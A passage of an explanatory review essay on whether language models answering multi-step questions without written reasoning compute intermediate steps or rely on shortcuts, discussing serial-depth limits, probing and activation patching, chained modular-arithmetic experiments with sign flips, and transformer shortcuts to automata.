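# Do language models that answer without written reasoning rely on shortcuts that fail to generalise?

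## Answering without written reasoning, and what counts as a shortcut

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When a question takes several steps to answer, the model can write out its working before stating the answer. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought, or CoT. The model can also answer without writing any working, in which case whatever solves the problem happens inside the network. Researchers call this implicit reasoning (also latent or no-CoT reasoning).

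"Answering without written reasoning" doesn't specify how a model finds its answer. A model that immediately gets a multi-step question right may have computed each intermediate result internally, in order. It may also have used a method that takes less computation but works only for questions like those in its training data. An observer can't tell which from the answer alone. The difference appears when the model gets an unfamiliar kind of question, and by then someone may already be relying on its answers.

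### A question with two hops

Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth? A version of this question opens Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*. It takes two steps, or hops. One hop leads from the actress to her birth year and the next from that year to the host country:

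Scarlett Johansson → **1984** → United States

The question never mentions 1984, the middle answer. This is called the bridge entity because it links the two hops. Johansson is the head entity, and the United States is the answer entity. A model that uses CoT writes "1984" before it answers. A model that answers at once can represent the year only as a pattern of numbers inside the network, if at all.

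*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), formally defines explicit and implicit reasoning. Given a question *x*, the model π first produces a trace of intermediate steps *z*, drawn from π(· | *x*), and then an answer *a*, drawn from π(· | *x*, *z*). The reasoning is explicit if the trace is written out as text and implicit if it stays in the network's internal states. Every network passes through internal states before producing an output, even when it merely retrieves a memorised reply, so a trace always exists formally. Researchers disagree about what it contains.

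### Layers, and why they limit serial work

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes for non-specialists. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The transformer then turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at a given token and layer is called the hidden state, or activation.

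Each layer adds two things to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from the same position and from earlier positions in the text, never from later ones. A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the state at each position separately. Much of the retrieval of stored facts seems to happen in the MLPs, according to the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*. If *h*₍ℓ₋₁₎ is the state that enters layer ℓ, the layer computes:

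*h*′₍ℓ₎ = *h*₍ℓ₋₁₎ + Attn(*h*₍ℓ₋₁₎)

*h*₍ℓ₎ = *h*′₍ℓ₎ + MLP(*h*′₍ℓ₎)

After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks one token based on those scores. A single run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token. To produce longer text, the system appends that token to the input and runs another forward pass.

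A model does a huge amount of computation in parallel within each layer, but its layers run in a fixed order, which limits work where one step needs the result of another. Layer 20 can use the output of layer 19 but cannot send anything back to layer 5. If the second hop needs "1984", the layers that turn a year into a host country have to come after the layers that produce the year. A chain of ten such steps has to fit, in order, into the same stack of layers.

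Writing out intermediate steps lifts the limit. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out that CoT is the only way for information in a transformer to get from later layers back to earlier ones. Once the model has written "1984", that token enters the first layer on the next forward pass, and all the layers are available again to work on it. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain that the depth of the network bounds the number of serial steps without CoT. They prove that with *T* written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of *T* simple logic gates can compute.

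Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind also quantify this limit with "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as single additions or multiplications, between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662 at the maximum input length. One hop takes a great many of these operations, so 11,662 operations amount to far fewer steps of reasoning.

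Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a close variant of the measure. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, a hidden state of *d* numbers and an input of *S* tokens, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and an input of 131,072 tokens. Its depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the width raises that to 5,160; doubling the number of layers raises it to 9,840. A model can therefore grow a great deal in parameters and gain very few serial steps, unless the growth goes into layers.

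### What makes something a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. The network could therefore sort the pictures correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. All three rules also work on new pictures made in the same way, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule the network uses.

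An in-distribution test uses problems of the same kind as the training problems. An out-of-distribution test uses problems that differ from the training problems in some stated way, and that difference determines which shortcuts the test can detect. For example, a test with random sizes exposes the pixel-counting rule, but a network that relies on position may still pass. For multi-step questions, the test problems might require more steps, present the given statements in a new order, or pair facts that never occurred together in training.

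Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by when they fail. For reasoning, it helps to add what the procedure leaves out. A shortcut gives right answers on familiar problems without computing what the answer depends on, such as the birth year in the Olympics question. That omission makes it fail when the familiar pattern breaks. The definition needs both the omission and the failure, because a model can fail on unfamiliar problems for other reasons, and it can skip the steps a person would take and still use a sound method. Discussions of implicit reasoning often conflate several different things.

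One is recall of a stored answer. Suppose a trivia page in the training data states that the United States hosted the Olympics in Johansson's birth year. The model then needs only a single retrieval and doesn't have to use the year. The answer is right, but the memory doesn't help with the same question about another actress. Geirhos and colleagues would call this overfitting, since it fails even in-distribution, but for multi-step questions it makes sense to treat it as the extreme case of a shortcut, one that works on only a single question. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a model recalls compound facts instead of inferring them, correcting a basic fact inside it will not correct the compound ones. For example, an engineer could correct a wrong birth year and the model would still give the wrong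 Olympic host.

Yang and colleagues describe two kinds of surface cue that could help a model answer which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name may often occur near "United States" in the training text, so the name alone suggests the answer. Or "United States" may be the most common reply to any request for a country, whoever the question is about. Both cues give the right answer for Johansson. They also point to the United States for Emma Stone, but she was born in 1988, the year of the Seoul Games, so the right answer is South Korea. Relying on either cue is a shortcut in the full sense because it works on many new questions of the familiar kind and fails on a predictable set of others.

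A valid algorithm is not a shortcut, even if it differs from the one a person would use. If a clock shows nine and its hand then makes eight jumps forward, each of a given number of hours, a person would probably track the hand after every jump. A network can add the jumps in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and reach the total in three rounds, with one more to add the starting hour. It never computes where the hand stood after the third jump, so a researcher who searched the network for that position would find nothing, yet the method is correct for any jumps. Modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, is among the problems that Li and colleagues, in their work on serial problems, class as easy to solve in parallel. Other tasks seem to allow no such rearrangement. For instance, complexity theorists widely conjecture that no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through arbitrarily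 long sequences of reshufflings in one pass.

A model can also follow the right steps but run out of layers. Suppose the birth year becomes available only at layer 40 of 60, while the network stores its knowledge of Olympic hosts around layer 25. The model has both facts, but it finds the birth year too late to use it in the second hop. These failures should increase with the number of steps, on familiar and unfamiliar problems alike, and extra layers or a written chain of thought should fix them. A surface cue, by contrast, can mislead the model even on a two-step problem. The two kinds of failure are not always separate in practice. Training rewards right answers however the network gets them, so when the full procedure does not fit in the available layers, a shortcut may be the best that training can find.

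Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues expect a language model's prediction to combine several pathways, from shallow matching of words that often occur together to proper multi-hop inference. A model may therefore answer a single question partly by reasoning and partly by taking a shortcut.

### Three ways to look inside

Since a right answer fits all of these procedures, researchers also examine the hidden states. They have three main tools.

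A probe is a small separate classifier. Researchers run the model on many questions, save the hidden states from one layer, and train the probe to predict some property from them, such as the birth year of the person in the question. The simplest probes are linear. They compute *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state, *W* and *b* are numbers fitted in training, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. If the probe succeeds on people outside its training set, the layer contains information about their birth years. More powerful probes are riskier because they may compute the property from other information in the hidden state. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites an earlier warning that they can pick up features the network does not use. One common check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its success reflects the probe's own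 ability to learn rather than information in the hidden state.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding step, normally used only after the last layer, to a state from a middle layer. This ranks words by how close they are to that state. If "1984" ranked first at layer 25 and "United States" at layer 45, that would look very much like two hops in order. The lens is only approximate. Middle layers may hold information in a format that the unembedding step does not fit, according to Barez and colleagues, so the lens can miss a value that is present.

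Both tools read the hidden state without changing it, so neither can show that the model *uses* what they find. In the Olympics question, "1984" may be visible because a famous actress's name brings up facts about her, including her profession, nationality and birth year, whatever the question asks. The model could then answer from the association between Johansson and the United States, and later layers may never use the year.

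Activation patching changes a model's activations to test whether the model uses the information in them. Researchers save some activations from a run on one input, overwrite the corresponding activations during a run on another input, and see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention among the method's other names. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower leads to "Paris" and one about the Colosseum leads to "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts to "Paris", that activation carried the information that changed the answer.

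For the Olympics question, the choice of the other input matters a good deal. A patch from the same question about Emma Stone might change "United States" to "South Korea", but the activation could encode Stone's identity or the finished answer instead of the year. A prompt about the winner of the 1988 Nobel Prize in Literature would be a better source, because it involves the year but neither Stone nor Seoul. If a patch from that prompt changed the answer to "South Korea", it would be strong evidence that the network uses the year as the bridge entity.

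Even patching can mislead, because the patched network combines two runs and can end up in a state that never arises in ordinary use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) offers tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input cause this, and warns that conclusions from them may be unreliable. If researchers erase a value and the answer stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the network didn't use the value, since it may hold a second copy or reach the answer another way.

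### The main positions

Researchers disagree about whether models that answer multi-step questions without written reasoning compute the intermediate steps internally or rely on shortcuts that fail to generalise. A paper by Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) states the shortcut view bluntly in its title, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. Others hold that models can compute the steps internally, but only under certain conditions. The survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Opening the Black Box*, comes close to this view. It collects evidence of both staged computation across layers and frequent shortcuts, and treats staged computation as an ability that appears only after the right training and within the limits set by the model's depth. Some researchers try to loosen those limits by changing the architecture, for example with looped layers, which run several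 times before the model produces a token.

The most recent position is that findings from smaller, older models, whose internals researchers could study, no longer apply to frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. The cause of such a change is not obvious. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that serial depth has grown only slowly in models with public weights, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, which Sheffield and colleagues think is possible.

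## A small model trained on chained arithmetic

Questions about actresses and Olympic Games are difficult to use as tests because nobody can be sure which combinations of facts appeared in a model's training text. Arithmetic avoids most of this problem, because an experimenter can generate the problems, train a small model on nothing else, and know every intermediate value in advance. Lin and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a transformer design that OpenAI published in 2019. They started from random weights, so the model learned all its arithmetic from their problems.

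Their model has 12 layers. It uses rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding where tokens stand relative to one another, which they chose to help it handle problems longer than those in training. A typical problem reads:

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?

The first step combines two numbers. Each later step combines a new number with the previous result, by addition or subtraction. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so counting restarts at 0 after 22. For example, 20 + 5 is 2, and 3 − 8 is 18. This keeps every value within a single token and avoids any difficulty with large numbers.

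The training problems had one to five steps. For each length from two to five, Lin and colleagues generated 25,000 templates (problems without their variable names) and wrote each template with two sets of letters. In early trials with only one set per template, the model failed on templates from its training data when the letters changed. The two operators were equally likely, and the variable was equally likely to come before or after the operator, so about a quarter of the steps after the first subtracted a variable from a number, as in b = 3 − a.

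A model could solve such problems by memorising partial results. If it had trained on f = 1 + 2, s = 3 − f, it could recall that these steps give 0 and compute only the last step of a longer problem that starts the same way. Lin and colleagues therefore removed every test problem that began with the same two or more steps as a training problem.

### When the steps come in order

In the first experiment, the steps always appeared in the order they had to be calculated. The model solved 100% of new problems with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, though both were longer than any in training.

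To see how, Lin and colleagues patched in activations from problems with different numbers. They measured the effect of each patch as

PE = (Logit_clean(*r*) − Logit_patched(*r*)) / Logit_clean(*r*)

where *r* is the right answer to the original problem and its logit is the model's score for it. A patch with no effect has a PE of 0, and one that wipes out the score for the right answer has a PE of 1. Single hidden states had only slight effects, so they patched blocks of two neighbouring layers by two neighbouring tokens.

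When the two problems differed only in their first number, the states that mattered lay roughly along a diagonal. The number's influence appeared at the end of step one in the early layers, at the end of step two in slightly deeper layers, and so on towards the answer.

That diagonal shows where information travels but not what the information is. In the problem a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, the value of d is 15. Lin and colleagues compared patches from two other problems. One, with a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10, uses different numbers but still makes d equal 15. The other, with a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 4, makes d equal 9. Patches from the problem with the same d stopped having an effect between the second and third steps, while patches from the problem with a different d continued to have one. By that point the network evidently carries the value of d and no longer depends on the numbers that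 produced it.

A third experiment limited how far back each token could attend. Each step takes up six tokens, so with a window of six, the token at the end of a step could attend only to that step, and accuracy on five-step problems collapsed. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous step. So the end of step four does not need to attend directly to the numbers in steps one and two, as one would expect if the end of step three already holds their combined result.

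These results are good evidence that the model, without written reasoning, computes each intermediate value and uses it in the next step. This is surprising given the paper's title, but the shortcuts do appear in the second experiment.

### When the steps are out of order

Lin and colleagues next trained the same kind of model on the same problems with the equations shuffled, using up to five different orders for each template. A problem might now begin with c = 4 + b, before b is defined.

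This model did far worse, even when the test problems put the steps back in their natural order. On those problems it scored 100% at two steps, 87% at three, 57% at four and 43% at five. At six steps, one more than in training, it scored 23%. Reversed and random orders gave similar scores, with both between 37% and 38% at five steps.

The errors were concentrated in problems that subtract a variable. Lin and colleagues call this the "Variable as Subtrahend Plight", where the subtrahend is the quantity being subtracted. On five-step problems in forward order, accuracy was 0.92 with no subtracted variable, 0.20 with one, 0.04 with two, 0.05 with three and 0.03 with four. With two or more subtracted variables, the model did no better than random guessing among the 23 possible answers, which would score about 0.04. With one subtracted variable, accuracy was higher on shorter problems, at 0.83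 for three steps and 0.33 for four.

The overall score of 43% at five steps does not show this split. If a quarter of the later steps subtract a variable, about 32% of five-step problems (0.75⁴) have no subtracted variable, and those problems account for roughly three-quarters of the model's right answers.

### Why a subtracted variable makes order matter

Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the model combines the numbers in order and ignores the variables. This gives the right answer to the problem above. Solving it step by step gives a = 8, b = 5 and c = 9, while combining the numbers in order gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which is also 9.

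If the middle step is changed to b = 3 − a, then a = 8, b = −5 and c = −1, which is 22 modulo 23. Chaining the numbers as before still gives 9. A figure in Lin and colleagues' paper shows a slightly different version of the shortcut, in which 3 − a contributes +3 because no minus sign precedes the 3. That version gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, which is also wrong.

It's easy to see where the trouble comes from by writing *x* for the value that enters a step and *k* for the step's new number. Only three things can happen to *x*:

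*x* → *x* + *k*

*x* → *x* − *k*

*x* → *k* − *x*

Adding *x* or subtracting a number from it keeps the sign in front of *x*. Subtracting *x* turns it into −*x*, which changes the sign of every earlier number because *x* contains them all. In the altered example, the 6 and the 2 start out positive but become negative in the result, c = 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1.

In general, let *c*₁ be the result of the first step. For each later step *i*, let *c*ᵢ be its new number with the sign it has in that step, and let *f*ᵢ be −1 if the step subtracts the variable and +1 if it doesn't. After *n* steps,

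answer = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ × (*f*ᵢ₊₁ × *f*ᵢ₊₂ × … × *f*ₙ)

so a number keeps its sign if an even number of flips come after it and changes sign if an odd number do. With no flips at all, every product in brackets is 1, and the answer is just the sum of the signed numbers. A sum comes out the same in any order. The model can then ignore the variable names, and it makes no difference whether the equations arrive forwards, backwards or shuffled. A single flip changes this, because the model has to know which numbers come before it. If the equations are shuffled, the only way to find out is to follow the names.

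On problems without flips, adding the signed numbers is therefore a valid algorithm, like adding the clock's jumps in pairs. It becomes a shortcut only if the model also applies it to problems with flips.

Lin and colleagues found some direct evidence of what the network does by patching a 24-layer GPT-2 trained on shuffled problems. They started from OpenAI's pretrained weights because the models that started from random weights were too inaccurate to study this way. On three-step problems without flips, only the tokens for the numbers and the output position affected the answer. The tokens for the variable names had no effect, whatever the order of the equations. When a step subtracted a variable, however, the token for that variable did affect the answer.

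They read this as confirmation of the shortcut. That reading is convincing for problems without flips, but on problems with flips the result suggests that the network does something other than chain numbers, because a network that chained numbers on every problem would not need a variable's token. The accuracy figures raise the same doubt about the original 12-layer model, which scored 0.83 on three-step problems with one flip. Pure chaining would get a problem with a flip right only by coincidence, about once in 23 tries.

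### Large models of 2024

Lin and colleagues then gave three-step problems to four large language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They told the models to answer directly and excluded any reply that contained working. Instead of arithmetic modulo 23, they used problems whose intermediate results all lie between 0 and 22.

GPT-4o scored nearly 100% when no step subtracted a variable and about 30% when both later steps did. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps can't explain the drop. The other models showed the same decline, and the two open-weight models did worse than GPT-4o and Claude.

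Rewriting the problems as sentences about people's apples made little difference. With zero, one and two subtracted variables, GPT-4o scored 94%, 47% and 28%, and Claude scored 98%, 79% and 35%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the order of the equations matters much less than the subtracted variables. That is mostly fair, though Claude's score with two subtracted variables fell from 35% to 5% when the sentences in the apple problems were in reverse order.

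Weakness at subtraction could be part of the explanation. *Can LLMs Subtract Numbers?* (2025) tested eight pretrained models and found subtraction much less accurate than addition. But the errors were concentrated in cases where the result was negative, and the models often gave the right number without its minus sign. The problems Lin and colleagues gave large models never produce a negative intermediate result, so a dropped minus sign in a single step can't account for the decline. Other calculation errors could still contribute. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models answering directly fail mainly at the arithmetic and much less at working out what to calculate.

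All four of these models are old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test on models from 2025 or 2026. Scores on other mathematics without CoT have risen since. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports 45% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition problems. In a newer, similar experiment, He, Fan and colleagues (2026, *Ceiling of a Task*) asked open-weight reasoning models for the combined effect of a series of reorderings of five objects. The models' accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased their CoT. Limited depth could explain that failure by itself, so it has little bearing on chained subtraction, which has an exact method that needs few layers.

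### Looking for the intermediate values

Lin and colleagues didn't look inside the large models, but an earlier study did. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to answer chained equations immediately. In one five-step example, E is 8, D is 5 less than E, C is 2 more than D, B is 5 more than C, and the model has to give A, which is 1 less than B.

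Yu trained simple probes to read each value from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The probes found the starting value and the final answer but could hardly find the values in between, especially in longer problems. Qwen still got 83% of four-step problems and 65% of five-step problems right. Yu concluded that the model relies on experience rather than working through the steps.

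Yu also probed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that other researchers had trained to do without CoT by gradually removing the written steps from its training examples. In this model, the values appeared one after another in successive layers. The second value began to appear at around layer 20 of 32 in three-step problems and around layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before it reached the last steps. Its accuracy fell from 78% at three steps to 32% at four and 5% at five. This is a clear case of a model that follows the right steps but has too few layers to finish them. Qwen, which showed no such sequence, was far more accurate.

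Yu writes every step of this example with the variable first, as in D = E − 5, so there are no sign flips. The model can add 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 and get the right answer, 9, without computing B, C or D. Failing to find those values is therefore not evidence that its method is unsound. But adding signed numbers can't fully explain the models' results. A plain sum shouldn't depend on the order of the equations, yet when Yu reversed them, Qwen's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 89% at three steps and from 65% to 15% at five, and Mistral's fell from 78% to 14% at three. Order mattered little for large models on Lin and colleagues' three-step problems, perhaps because those problems were so short.

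Yu's probes also read only the last token, and a model can store an intermediate value at an earlier one. The small model that Lin and colleagues trained on ordered problems stores its results at the end of each step. If Qwen did the same, Yu's probes could miss those results.

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, lists Yu's study among those that treat a failed probe as evidence that the information is absent, and shows that this inference can be wrong. Merin changed a single digit in a word problem and compared the resulting states at the last token. The comparison showed that four models represented the digit there, yet an ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, mostly failed to read it. The objection is weaker against Yu's study, because the probes that failed had to work on new kinds of question. Ordinary probes read copied digits almost perfectly when the prompts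 differ only in their numbers, as Yu's do.

Besides using probes, Merin intervened on Qwen2.5-7B's internal state in two-step problems of the form b = d₁ ± d₂, a = k ± b, which include subtracted variables. The model gets about 69% of random problems of this kind right when it answers directly. Merin paired problems that the model had solved and that had the same answer but different values of b. For each pair, Merin copied the model's entire state from one problem into the other, in every layer, at all five token positions between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. If the model had computed b and passed it along through those positions, its answer should have changed to the one that combines the original k with the other problem's b. This happened in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the state at the token for d₁ or d₂ produced that change in 88% to 90% of pairs.

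So this model does not carry b separately towards the answer. It seems to compute the answer late, from the digits themselves, whose tokens matter until layer 23 of 28. When Merin used pairs of problems with the same k but different answers, replacing the five positions produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs. The model may therefore weakly pass along something that depends on b, mostly through the "=" sign just before the answer. *All for One* (2025) describes a similar process for mental arithmetic in large language models more generally. The last token receives information from the other tokens in a few middle layers, and the meaningful computation then happens at that last token, late in the network.

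This is quite unlike the diagonal in Lin and colleagues' first experiment. A model that collects all the numbers and combines them in its last few layers has few layers in which to calculate one step after another, but it could readily compute a plain signed sum. But Merin points out that a memorised table of answers for each combination of three digits would produce the same results, and the evidence comes from one model and single-digit problems.

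### A shortcut or a harder problem

Lin and colleagues conclude that language models "are relying on shortcuts rather than engaging in true reasoning". Their own training data casts doubt on this for the shuffled problems. A shortcut should at least work on familiar problems, but about 68% of the five-step problems in training contain at least one subtracted variable, so plain chaining gets most of them wrong. Training should have penalised it heavily. The 12-layer model seems to have learned the easy part of the task and failed to learn the rest, rather than to have adopted a rule that worked well enough in training.

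Its follow-up experiments support that reading. Doubling the number of layers in a model trained from random weights didn't help, and adding more orderings of each template to the training data mostly made the model overfit sooner. But starting from pretrained weights and then adding more templates helped a lot. The scores below are for five-step problems in forward order. The first row is an estimate of how common each type of problem is in the training data, assuming each step after the first has a one-in-four chance of subtracting its variable.

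| Subtracted variables | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of five-step training problems | 32% | 42% | 21% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 12 layers, random start | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 24 layers, pretrained start | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| The same, with 50,000 templates per length | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| The same, with 500,000 five-step templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

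A model that solves 92% of problems with three flips isn't chaining numbers. Scores were somewhat lower when the equations came in random order, but the last row still shows 81% for three flips. The simplest explanation for the low scores in the four-flip column is that the model had seen hardly any such problems. Only about 100 of the original 25,000 five-step templates (0.4%) have four subtracted variables. There would be about 200 in a set of 50,000 templates and about 2,000 in a set of 500,000, and accuracy rises from 5% with the original set to 25% and 47% with the larger ones.

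Lin and colleagues argue instead that more data helps slightly at the lengths seen in training but leaves the underlying flaw in place, since the model still can't track variables and calculate step by step. The failure at four flips does show that the larger models haven't learned a fully general procedure, which would handle the fourth flip about as well as the third. But Lin and colleagues understate the gain by calling a rise from 5% to 47% "slight".

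Problems with flips are also harder in themselves. The sign of each number depends on whether the number of later flips is odd or even. This function is called parity, and transformers are known to struggle with it. Weights that compute it exist, but training rarely finds them. Changing any single input changes the answer, and *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) showed that when a transformer fits such a function, small changes to its weights can sharply increase its error. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proved that the weights for parity are such a small share of all possible weights that a random start will almost surely miss them. Both results concern long inputs, and a five-step problem has at most four flips, so they may explain the difficulty here but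 don't prove it.

The small model could handle flips or shuffling alone, but it had trouble with the two combined. When Lin and colleagues trained it on ordered equations, its accuracy on seven-step problems hardly changed with the number of subtracted variables. The model trained on shuffled equations scored 90% or more on five-step problems without flips. When a problem has both, the model has to work out the order of the steps from the variable names and then apply the flips in that order.

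Lin and colleagues think even the model's success on ordered problems depends on a pattern. Each step uses the variable from the step just before, so the model can ignore the names and combine each new number with the latest result. It probably does ignore the names, but in ordered problems they carry no information. The model still computes the values on which the answer depends, at lengths it never trained on, so it is following a stepwise procedure, though one that works on a narrow range of problems. That procedure would presumably fail on shuffled equations, although Lin and colleagues report no such test.

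In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) tested whether a small transformer can learn to follow variable names. They trained a model similar to the one above, also with 12 layers and rotary positions, on short programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the model must give the value of the variable named on the last line. To do so, it has to follow a chain of up to four assignments, such as w = j, j = k, k = 2, with lines from other chains mixed in. After training, it answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

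The model took a long time to learn a general method. For the first 800 training steps it guessed. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it picked the number in the first or second line of the program, which is often the right answer. Accuracy was still at that level at step 14,000, so anyone who examined the model then would have found a shortcut. Accuracy later rose to over 99%, and patching then showed values moving along the chain of assignments from one attention component to the next. The finished model still uses the shortcut in some programs where the answer is on the first line, and the general method is built on top of it.

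A small change to training can also fix some failures. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a two-layer model that failed completely at multiplication under standard training. It reached 99% accuracy after researchers added a training objective that made it keep track of running sums.

Neither experiment reproduces the task on which Lin and colleagues' model failed. The programs involve no arithmetic, and every variable has its value before another line refers to it, so the model is never given a chain in reverse order. It is still untested whether a small transformer could learn to follow names and flip signs together if it had enough examples of every combination.

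## Following a changing state and adding two numbers

A signed sum can solve some chained equations without producing any of the values in between. Many other step-by-step problems allow a similar saving, including some where the order of the steps matters. Computer scientists describe these problems with finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the latest input:

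*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, *σ*ₜ)

where *q*ₜ is the state after step *t* and *σ*ₜ is the input at that step. A light switch is an automaton with two states. A ball hidden under one of three cups, which someone keeps swapping, gives an automaton with three.

A transformer that applied the rule once per layer would need *T* layers to find the state after *T* inputs. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a number of layers proportional to log *T* is always enough.

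### Combining moves in pairs

The method combines moves instead of following the state. Suppose the cups stand in places 1, 2 and 3. Move L swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, and move R swaps those in places 2 and 3. Each move can be written as a list of where a ball ends up if it starts in place 1, 2 or 3, so L is 213 and R is 132. Two moves in a row can be written the same way. L followed by R takes a ball from place 1 to place 3, from place 2 to place 1, and from place 3 to place 2, which gives 312.

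For the eight moves L R L L R L R L, the work goes like this:

| Round | Lists |
|---|---|
| Start | 213, 132, 213, 213, 132, 213, 132, 213 |
| 1 | 312, 123, 231, 231 |
| 2 | 312, 312 |
| 3 | 231 |

The final list shows that a ball that starts in place 1 ends in place 2. Following the ball move by move gives the same result, since it goes to places 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and finally 2.

The combinations within a round don't depend on one another, so a layer can make them all at once. Eight moves take three rounds, 100 take seven and 1,000 take ten. The method is exact for every sequence, but it needs a wider network, which has to carry a destination for every possible starting state.

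Some automata need even less depth. The state of a light switch depends only on whether the number of presses is odd or even. Attention can add up the presses in a single layer, and the MLP can then compute whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of layers doesn't have to grow with *T* for a large class of automata, which includes the three cups but not reshuffling five objects.

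Liu and colleagues call all of these solutions "shortcuts" because they use far fewer layers than there are steps. Geirhos and colleagues used the word differently. A shortcut in Liu and colleagues' sense may be exact, in which case it is a valid algorithm.

### What training finds

To see whether training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with up to 16 layers, on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs predicted more than 99% of the states correctly on new sequences. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because training used at most a million sequences, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences even with only two possible inputs per step. But training was unstable, and many runs did much worse than the best one.

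The successful networks then failed on problems that differed only slightly from their training. For the light switch, about half of the training inputs were presses. When Liu and colleagues changed that proportion, accuracy fell, although the rule and the length of the sequences stayed the same. They suspected that the network counts the presses and then converts the count into odd or even. If each of 100 inputs has a 50% chance of being a press, only about one sequence in 60,000 contains more than 70 presses, so the network had almost no chance to learn that 83 is odd. When they sorted the errors by the number of presses, the results fitted this explanation.

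Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Varying the position labels during training reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state at every step, kept perfect accuracy on both tests. So did a transformer that Liu and colleagues biased to attend to recent tokens and trained to write out each state before the next.

Counting presses would always give the right answer if the network could tell whether any count is odd or even. A network that has learned to do this only for common counts is taking a shortcut in both senses of the word.

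### Two ways to track a shuffle

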